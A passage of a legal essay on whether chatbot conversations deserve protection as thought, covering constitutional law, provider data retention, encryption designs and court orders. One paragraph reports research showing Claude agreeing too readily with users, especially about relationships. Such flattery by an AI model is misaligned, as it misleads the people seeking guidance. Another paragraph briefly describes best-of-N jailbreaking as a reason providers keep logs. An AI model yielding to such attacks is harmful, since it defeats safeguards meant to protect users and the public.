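The claim that a chat is thought might seem to fit better under the Fifth Amendment. *Schmerber v. California* (1966) established that the amendment lets the government compel physical evidence, such as blood, but not testimony.

In *Incriminating Thoughts*, Nita Farahany (2012) shows that the line between physical and testimonial evidence works badly for the contents of a mind. In her hypothetical, a home video shows two masked men attacking a woman. She hits one of them on the back of the head, and the other kills her with a hammer. The police rightly suspect her husband, who sits silent in the interrogation room. They could scan his brain for an injury, measure his reactions to a photograph of his wife, retrieve his memories of the night, or elicit responses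 in his brain to their questions. Each method would produce physical evidence, so a judge who applied *Schmerber* literally would allow all of them. Farahany thinks most people would find that result wrong.

She proposes replacing the old pair of categories with four. Evidence can identify a person, arise automatically in the body, preserve something (as photographs, papers and memories do), or consist of an utterance, spoken or silent. She thinks the privilege against self-incrimination exists because a suspect under questioning would otherwise have to choose between lying, being punished for contempt and incriminating himself. He doesn't face that choice over something he has already recorded voluntarily.

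Farahany's article only partly supports Ruth. Ruth's log is a voluntary record, and Farahany predicts that the privilege will not cover such records, though she finds this troubling. Because she groups papers with memories, the rule that lets police read a diary could one day let them read a memory directly. She doubts that other parts of the Constitution would protect mental privacy. Her article gives good reason to write new law, but it doesn't show that Ruth has a claim now.

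*A Modest Defense of Mind Reading* accepts the result that worries Farahany. It argues that evidence is testimonial only if the suspect performs a communicative act, so at least some mind-reading devices would be constitutional. If that is right, proving that her log is thought would not help Ruth under the Fifth Amendment, because the amendment would not protect even a thought that police read straight from her brain.

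Dov Fox (2010), in *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control*, gives a more generous account, in which the right to silence protects a person's control over his own mental life. Ruth exercised that control when she chose to type, but she did not choose to tell a prosecutor. This might matter because, according to the philosophical study *Mental Privacy*, learning what someone thinks means beginning to think with her, which is disruptive if she isn't ready. The study therefore argues against learning the thoughts a person holds back in a diary. Ruth wasn't ready on Tuesday, since she hadn't made up her mind. It is less clear that she can still object after acting on the idea.

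### The right that allows no exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets governments limit only how people manifest a religion or belief, so they may not limit thought itself. The committee that monitors the treaty wrote in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

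No court has defined in detail what counts as a thought under Article 18. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, examined the right's scope and possible violations in an October 2021 report, *Freedom of thought*. In the advance text (United Nations, 2021), he covers surveillance and new technologies, among other subjects, and asks the UN's human rights bodies to clarify what the freedom includes. The EU's diplomatic service admitted in an event notice, *Freedom of Thought* (EEAS, 2021), that few people understand what the right protects in practice.

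Article 18 appeals to Ruth's lawyer because it has no exceptions, but that will also make judges wary of applying it to chat logs. If a log counted as thought, no court could order OpenAI to hand it over, even if it showed a user planning a murder for next week. Judges can avoid that result only by defining thought narrowly, as the German Federal Constitutional Court did when it treated notes about crimes as outside the core of private life. American judges have a further reason to avoid the question, because when the United States joined the covenant in 1992, it declared that people could not enforce these articles in its courts without further legislation.

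### Why a court might refuse

Unlike a diary, the chatbot answered Ruth. McCarthy-Jones replies that thinking often happens through dialogue. He cites Socrates and the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls the idea that people can think alone a "solipsistic illusion". But protecting all thinking through dialogue would cover far too much. Two burglars discussing which house to rob are also thinking through dialogue, and nobody suggests that the police may never listen to them. Limiting the protection to exploratory conversations would still cover burglars who haven't yet chosen a house.

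The model also influences what the user says. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude agreed too readily with users in 9 percent of conversations where they sought guidance about their lives, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. In these cases, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. If a model had told Ruth that her brother was a bully, her next message might have been angrier than anything she would have thought on her own. Anthropic says it halved the rate for relationships in a later model, but even a model that never flatters users influences them through the questions it asks and the words it suggests.

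This objection also weakens the prosecution's use of the log. Michael Price, the lawyer who represented Chatrie, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that with chat logs, "There's no guessing at what your thought process is". But if the model partly produced the user's words, a jury does have to guess. A prosecutor who tells the judge that the log is a joint product can't easily tell the jury that it shows what Ruth was thinking.

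Other people may already have read the conversation. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that chatbot companies share chat data with cloud providers, safety contractors and firms whose staff review conversations. Some companies also send alarming conversations to the police. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes armed police responding to one such conversation in Strasbourg, and says that automated systems flag them for people to check. Under *Warshak*, customers can keep their privacy even when a provider has a right to look. That is enough to require a warrant, but it is weaker support for an absolute rule, because someone besides Ruth may sometimes look.

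The most serious objection is that criminal trials need evidence of intent. The difference between murder and manslaughter, or between fraud and a mistake on a form, often depends on what the defendant was thinking. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* points out that logs often serve as circumstantial evidence and that defendants can still refuse to testify. That right protects a defendant much less when the prosecutor can read an hour of her reasoning aloud. But a rule excluding all such logs would protect people who planned a killing as well as people who talked themselves out of one.

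American courts have also ordered a senator and a company president to produce their diaries. A judge who protected Ruth's log as thought would have to explain why typing to OpenAI deserves more protection than writing in a notebook that nobody else has seen. One could reasonably answer that the diary cases were wrongly decided, but then a court would first have to change the law for diaries.

### How many conversations are reflective

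Companies that run chatbots have measured how people use them, but none uses a category that quite matches reflective conversation. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a 2025 study, divides messages into asking, doing and expressing. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives a narrower figure for relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance started with a million conversations and kept about 639,000 from different users, while its *Economic Index June 2026 report* measures all personal use. Gallup instead surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in November 2026.

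| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations University | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations seeking advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic or sexual role-play | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude conversations asking what to do in one's own life | About 6% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages that express something, including reflection and play | 11% |
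| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude conversations for any personal use | About 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |
| Gallup | Young people who had used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Gallup | Young people who had asked AI for advice | 68% |

At 2.5 billion messages a day, even 1.9 percent is more than 47 million messages. Gallup's figures are much higher because Gallup counts someone who confides in a chatbot once a year the same as someone who does so every night. A rule for reflective conversations would therefore cover a small part of most accounts, but a large share of young users might need it at some point.

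The differences between the counts also show how much they depend on the definition. The 2026 study would count Ruth's Tuesday conversation as guidance if its classifier detected that she was deciding whether to make a false claim. The study then put each conversation under its most prominent topic, which for hers could be money, law, ethics or relationships.

### Whether software could do the sorting

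A rule that protected only reflective conversations would need a way to find them. Anthropic's researchers classified conversations by having a model read the transcripts. The *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that three people who labelled 100 of the conversations agreed with the model about the type of conversation 84.3 percent of the time. That is good enough for a study of averages, but a legal rule that relied on this method would leave many users either exposed or wrongly protected.

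Because reflective conversations are rare, a filter with a low error rate could still wrongly protect many ordinary ones. If 29,000 of a million conversations are reflective, and a filter finds 84 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others, it would miss about 4,600 reflective conversations and protect more than 48,000 ordinary ones. About two-thirds of the conversations it protected would be ordinary. The 5 percent is an assumption, but a much better filter would still make thousands of errors.

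The boundaries of these categories are also somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic used a separate question to find emotionally significant conversations, and 14 percent of those it found fell outside its categories. Many of these were about medical information, dreams or poems, which the researchers had deliberately excluded as information-seeking. But a man who asks what his recurring dream about his dead father means is reflecting in the ordinary sense of the word. Some coaching conversations also turned into companionship, so a user's first message isn't enough to categorize a conversation.

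The human checkers had trouble agreeing on exact topics, because people cover several in one conversation. For example, one conversation about problems at work mixed advice about a colleague, career coaching and possible burnout. Ruth's conversation mixes a claim form, a debt and a quarrel. A single label for all of it would either protect her remark about the laptop or expose everything she wrote about her brother, so someone would have to divide it line by line.

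Software could still reduce the number of people who read the log. Anthropic already lets outside researchers study conversations by having Claude read a sample and answer fixed questions about each one. A court could similarly have a model mark the reflective passages, and have a person outside the investigation check only those that either side disputes. Ruth's lawyer and the prosecutor would both need to see the model's instructions. Investigators would read less, but the model would read the whole log, and a human checker might too. Applying McCarthy-Jones's absolute rule to a log would therefore break it, because the rule forbids even this reading.

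### Protection that stops short of immunity

A court or legislature could instead protect conversations because of their purpose, as it already does for work product. Daily Journal's *The illusion of the confidant* quotes the Michigan judge in *Warner*, who described what the company wanted as "internal mental impressions reformatted through software". That is about as close as an American judge has come to describing a chat as thought, but he could protect it because Warner was preparing for a lawsuit. A court can confirm a lawsuit from outside evidence, but when someone uses a chatbot to work out their feelings, the conversation itself is usually the only evidence of that purpose, and any defendant could claim it afterwards.

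Another option is to protect all chats to some degree and reflective ones more. The warrant that EFF asks for would be the minimum. For more intimate chats, a judge could borrow rules from the federal wiretap statute of 1968, which generally requires investigators to explain why ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work. It also requires them to limit how much irrelevant conversation they collect. Such a rule would help Ruth a good deal. Investigators could learn when her laptop died from the date it last went online or from a repair shop, so they would struggle to show that they needed her conversation about her brother. They probably could show that need in a murder case with no body and no witnesses. This approach resembles the German weighing of interests, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a chat is a thought.

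The law could also let investigators read a log but restrict what prosecutors do with it. It already bars punishing anyone for a thought alone. In *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?*, Mendlow finds the usual explanations for this rule inadequate and grounds it in freedom of mind. The case of Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, shows the rule's strength and limits. Valle had online discussions with strangers about kidnapping and eating women, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy. The trial judge overturned that verdict because the evidence showed only fantasy, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015. But the rule had not kept his fantasies private, since his wife, the police, the jury and the newspapers had all read them by then.

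A stronger restriction would bar prosecutors from using someone's deliberation about whether to do something as proof that she later did it. They could still use questions about how to do it. Under this rule, the man suspected of killings in Florida, who asked how best to conceal the crime, would get no protection. Ruth's Tuesday conversation would stay out of her trial, but the jury would still see her Thursday message, which reports something she had already done. The rule would also remove the unfairness that four German judges saw in interpreting a person's struggle with an impulse in light of what happened afterwards. The line between whether and how is not always clear, because a person wondering whether to cheat an insurer may well ask how often insurers check. Judges would have to decide such cases sentence by sentence, but they already do that when they redact documents, and a question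 about method is easier to recognise than a thought.

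## How storage and deletion change the answer

The rules about reading Ruth's log matter only if somebody has a copy of it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices. The Supreme Court noted this in a footnote to *Chatrie*, along with Google's statement that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

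The Court protected records that Google had already stopped keeping on its servers. Police can still read a suspect's location history on his phone, but they used geofence warrants to find out whose phone to look at. Cloud storage mattered to Chatrie because the police found him through Google's servers, though Justice Kagan wrote that it "makes no real difference to the user", who sees the data on his screen either way.

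Chatbot companies can't simply copy Google, because phones can't run the largest models and a user's words have to reach a server to get an answer. But the company can choose how long to keep those words and whether its staff can read them.

### How long providers keep a chat

OpenAI keeps Ruth's Tuesday conversation until she deletes it, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Her photographs of the wet floor may remain after she deletes the conversation, because ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately. Temporary chats never appear in her history, but OpenAI can keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

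Anthropic sets the same 30 days for deleted Claude conversations, but it can keep some data much longer. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, it can keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't affect models that Anthropic has already trained. If automated systems flag a chat for breaking Anthropic's rules, the company can keep the text for two years and the software's score of the chat for seven years.

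The score is much closer to a bank's business record than Ruth's words are, because the company produces it for its own purposes. A prosecutor might argue that the score isn't the contents of a communication, and that the Stored Communications Act therefore doesn't require a warrant for it. Ruth's lawyer could answer that the Act defines contents to include a message's "purport", and that a high score for fraud reveals what the conversation was about.

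Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months, unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. It keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. But people review some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes her history, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google disconnects them from her account before outside reviewers see them. A warrant that named Ruth would probably miss a reviewed copy of her chat, though a search for her words might find it.

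Deleting a conversation helps the user most when no one is investigating yet. If Ruth deletes the conversation on Friday and her insurer takes two months to become suspicious, a warrant to OpenAI will probably produce only account data. If the insurer calls the police in the second week, the police can ask OpenAI to keep the remaining copy while they apply for a warrant, as the investigators in *Rosenow* did.

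Deleting chats can also get a user into legal trouble. Once she expects a lawsuit, she must keep relevant evidence, like any other party. Someone who erases chats to hinder a police investigation risks a criminal charge like the one against Samuel Tunick, who is accused of wiping his phone at Atlanta's airport. A person who always used temporary chats, starting long before any dispute, has a much better defence.

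### Business accounts that keep nothing

Some businesses have agreements under which the provider stores none of their text. Without such an agreement, Anthropic deletes what it receives through its API within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has not offered zero retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. It stores their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

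Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A company that deletes each request as soon as it has answered can't see the pattern. Anthropic adds that its staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as after its software flags something. Those reviewers can't alter the record of what they opened.

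Even when the model provider doesn't retain conversations, somebody else often has the record. Suppose Ruth's employer offers its staff a counselling app that runs on a Claude model. Anthropic might keep nothing, while the employer saves every conversation so that staff can return to it. The insurer's lawyers would then send their demand to her employer, and she would probably be more upset about that than about Anthropic having a copy.

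### Servers that their owners can't read

On an ordinary server, an engineer with enough access can read whatever the machine is processing. Confidential computing seals off part of the machine from its owner. The processor encrypts the memory it uses for the task. Before sending anything, the user's device asks for cryptographic proof that the server is running approved software.

Apple has used a design of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. Its servers keep nothing after they answer, Apple's staff have no special access to the servers while they run, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's 2026 extension to machines in Google's data centres. Google has a similar system for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promised that nobody but the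 user could see the data, "not even Google". The Gemini app, where people hold long conversations, still runs on Google's ordinary terms.

Meta applied the idea to whole conversations in May 2026. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* presents Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta says it can't read the messages and doesn't save them. They also disappear from the user's screen by default. If all this works as described, Meta couldn't produce Ruth's conversation for a judge.

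Users have to trust that it works. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 parts of the layer that should let outsiders check on Meta. The firm found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and nobody had set up the other ten. This casts doubt on the checking but isn't evidence that Meta could read anyone's messages. Ruth could also undo the protection by taking a screenshot.

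### Keys that only the user holds

Incognito Chat wouldn't have suited Ruth, who came back on Thursday to the conversation she had started on Tuesday. Confer and Lumo, two smaller chatbots, save a history that the companies that run them can't open.

Confer is a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal. According to heise online's *Confer*, the user registers with a passkey, a login credential that her device can protect with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The keys to her chats derive from the passkey and stay on her device, and the model runs on a sealed server.

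Lumo is a chatbot from Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email. A model could in theory work on text without decrypting it, but Proton says replies have taken more than a day in experiments with this technique. Lumo's server therefore decrypts each message, answers it and keeps no log. The app then encrypts the conversation for storage with keys that only the user's password can unlock. The weak point is the short time when Proton's server has readable text, because users have only the company's word that it records nothing.

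Under Proton's *Lumo Privacy Policy*, the company discloses the little data it has only on a binding request from the German authorities, so American police would have to work through Germany. Going through a foreign government can work for account data. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes how Proton gave the Swiss authorities data about an activist's email account, which they passed to the FBI. Encryption would hide what Ruth wrote, but police could still learn that she was a customer.

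Once she has replaced the laptop, Ruth could do without a provider by running a freely downloadable model on her own computer, though it would be weaker than ChatGPT. Any log would be a file on her disk, which would put her in almost the same position as someone who keeps a notebook in a drawer.

### One paragraph under seven designs

Suppose that two weeks after Ruth typed "I could just put it down", the police and her insurer both want the paragraph containing those words. Suppose also that each design in the table works as its maker describes and that nobody took a screenshot.

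| Design | Who has a readable copy | Warrant to the provider | Civil demand | Preservation order | Would Ruth have to be compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saved chat | Ruth and OpenAI | The paragraph | Ruth must produce it | OpenAI and Ruth must keep it | Not by the police |
| Deleted or temporary chat | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | The paragraph, if it is still there | Ruth has nothing left; OpenAI may have a copy | Saves OpenAI's copy if it comes in time | No |
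| De-identified copy for training | The provider, without her name | Probably nothing, unless it searches for her words | The same difficulty | Keeps the text, still without her name | No |
| Business account with zero retention | Her employer, if its app saves chats | Nothing, but police can go to the employer | The employer's copy | The employer must keep its copy | No, if the employer has a copy |
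| Confidential computing, nothing saved | Nobody | Account data at most | Questions to Ruth under oath | No text to keep | Yes, to testify |
| Saved history under her own key | Ruth | Scrambled text and account data | Ruth must produce it | Provider keeps scrambled text; Ruth must keep her key | Yes, to unlock it |
| Model on her own computer | Ruth | No provider to serve; police need her computer | Ruth must produce it | Ruth must keep it | Only if police can't open the computer |

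When nobody has a readable copy, the prosecutor can only learn what Ruth typed by asking her. Her answer would clearly be testimony, and she could refuse to give it. A setting she has never opened may therefore determine whether her paragraph is somebody's record or something only she can disclose.

If a user holds the only key to her logs, the answer depends on her state's rule about passwords and, with Confer, on whether her fingerprint releases the key.

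### Terms of use as part of the design

Two services that store chats the same way can leave their users in different legal positions, because judges also consider the services' terms. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff used Anthropic's privacy policy as evidence that the conversations were not confidential.

Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It also shows the message "Humans review some saved chats", as TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reports. The message comes close to the kind of announcement that, according to *Warshak*, might defeat customers' privacy. A prosecutor could also use it to distinguish *Chatrie*, where Kagan stressed how much Google had left out of its prompt for Location History.

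The distinction would have some force, but the message tells users about reviewers who improve a product and doesn't mention police. Users who turn the setting off also lose some connected apps, and Google still keeps their chats for 72 hours. These conditions look like the ordinary kind that didn't count against Chatrie.

OpenAI has argued that its users agreed to disclosure. A ChatGPT user is suing the company in federal court in California for allegedly passing her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case because "she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had cited its users' privacy when it tried to keep 20 million chats from the newspapers. Those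 positions don't strictly conflict, since someone can accept disclosure to a business partner and not to the New York Times's lawyers. But prosecutors can now quote OpenAI's argument against any user who claims that her chats were private.

The following month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The suit could also affect criminal cases. If OpenAI wins by showing that its terms disclosed the reviews, that would help prosecutors argue that users knew other people might read their chats. A win for the users would give them a ruling that ordinary people reasonably thought otherwise.

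A provider's terms can also strengthen a user's claim. Justice Gorsuch relied on Google's agreement when he concluded that Chatrie owned his location data. A provider could promise in its contract to treat chats as the user's property and to refuse any demand for them without a warrant. That would cost far less than sealed servers, but the protection would last only until the company changed the contract. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave existing Claude users until 8 October to accept new terms and decide whether it could train on their chats.

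### Can a court order a service to start recording?

A court might still order a company that keeps no logs to start keeping them. In 2006 film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a search engine that helped people find pirated films. The site didn't log its visitors' requests, which stayed in its servers' working memory for no more than about six hours. In May 2007 a magistrate judge ordered TorrentSpy to start saving the requests and to hand them over. TorrentSpy objected that logging would break its privacy policy, according to eWeek's *Court Ruling on E-Discovery Postponed to Aug. 16*.

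Cooper (2007), in *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*, upheld the magistrate judge's order. Federal rules let a party demand "electronically stored information", and she held that this includes data in working memory, however briefly it stays there. The rules require only that someone can obtain the data, and TorrentSpy could copy it. A month before the magistrate judge's hearing, the site had begun to route requests through an outside company, but this didn't excuse it because it could switch back at any time. Having its servers in the Netherlands didn't excuse it either.

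The judge also rejected a defence based on the Stored Communications Act, because the site was the intended recipient of its visitors' requests, not a carrier of messages between other people. A plaintiff who wanted a chatbot company to start recording prompts would argue that the company is likewise their intended recipient.

EFF's *Public Interest Groups Urge Court to Block Radical Expansion of Discovery Rules* had attacked the magistrate judge's order, arguing that no court would force a company to record its telephone calls. Cooper replied that she was imposing nothing on anyone outside the case. The magistrate judge had carefully considered the burden on these defendants, the studios had no other reasonable way to get the evidence, and the order required TorrentSpy to mask its visitors' IP addresses.

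*Bunnell* is a trial court's decision and doesn't bind other judges. Its facts also made the privacy claim unusually weak. Cooper thought BitTorrent users had little privacy to protect because they show their addresses to every other downloader. A judge deciding whether to require a service to record people's conversations about their marriages would have much stronger privacy interests to consider. Even Judge Wang's 2025 order only required OpenAI to stop deleting chats it already stored, and it didn't cover zero-retention customers.

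Still, Lumo closely fits the reasoning of *Bunnell*, since Proton's server has readable text that Proton could save. Confidential computing is a better answer to that reasoning. Meta would argue that it can't obtain the messages at all, so it would pass the test that TorrentSpy failed. A plaintiff could reply that Meta can rewrite its own software, just as TorrentSpy could reroute its traffic. But TorrentSpy only had to undo a recent change, while Meta would have to stop offering the feature it had advertised.

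No appeals court has said how far a judge can go in ordering a company to write software for investigators. In 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped its demand after it found another way to unlock the phone.

### What it costs to keep nothing

The Tumbler Ridge shootings provide the strongest case for keeping logs. OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in 2025, and staff reviewed it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shootings, OpenAI wrote that it had banned the account that June but had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police. The shootings came eight months after the ban.

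British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, claims that one call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shootings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims over the attack. Nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a report about a banned account. OpenAI has loosened its threshold for reporting accounts to the police and says it would report the same account today.

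If Van Rootselaar had used something like Incognito Chat, OpenAI would have had no account activity to review, and so no decision to defend. Software inside a sealed server could still check messages, refuse a request or show a crisis line number. But alerting a person would mean sending data out of the server, and the company could then no longer promise that nobody else can see what users type. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker can't see the questions.

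A lower threshold for reports also has drawbacks. Someone who had read the notes in the German diary case of 1989 in time might have prevented a killing, but many people write down violent thoughts and never act on them. A company that reports more of these people will send the police to more who needed a therapist. After the Tumbler Ridge shootings, the Canadian government threatened a new law, and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution.

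Most of the law in the earlier cases also doesn't apply to a voluntary report, because no one compels it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Rosenow*. If a statute required providers to search chats and report them, users could argue that the company was searching for the government. Ruth has little to fear from voluntary reports. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers ChatGPT, lets a provider volunteer messages in certain emergencies, and a false claim for a laptop is far less serious than those.

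Logs also matter to people whom a chatbot may have harmed. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province. The plaintiffs were suing a company that controlled the main evidence against it, and the public had to wait for Judge Corley's ruling in December. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, however, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and based their lawsuit against OpenAI on them. They might have needed his password if he had used Lumo, and they might never have known what the chatbot wrote to him if he had used a service that saved nothing.

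Providers could reduce this conflict by separating the copy they need for safety from the copy the user wants to keep. Anthropic settled on 30 days for detecting misuse of its most capable models. A provider could keep chats readable for 30 days, hold flagged ones for longer, and then encrypt the rest with a key only the user has. It could not train on the encrypted chats, and some families would lose evidence because nothing flagged the conversation in time. Ruth could still reread her Tuesday conversation a year later, but the police would have to get it from her.
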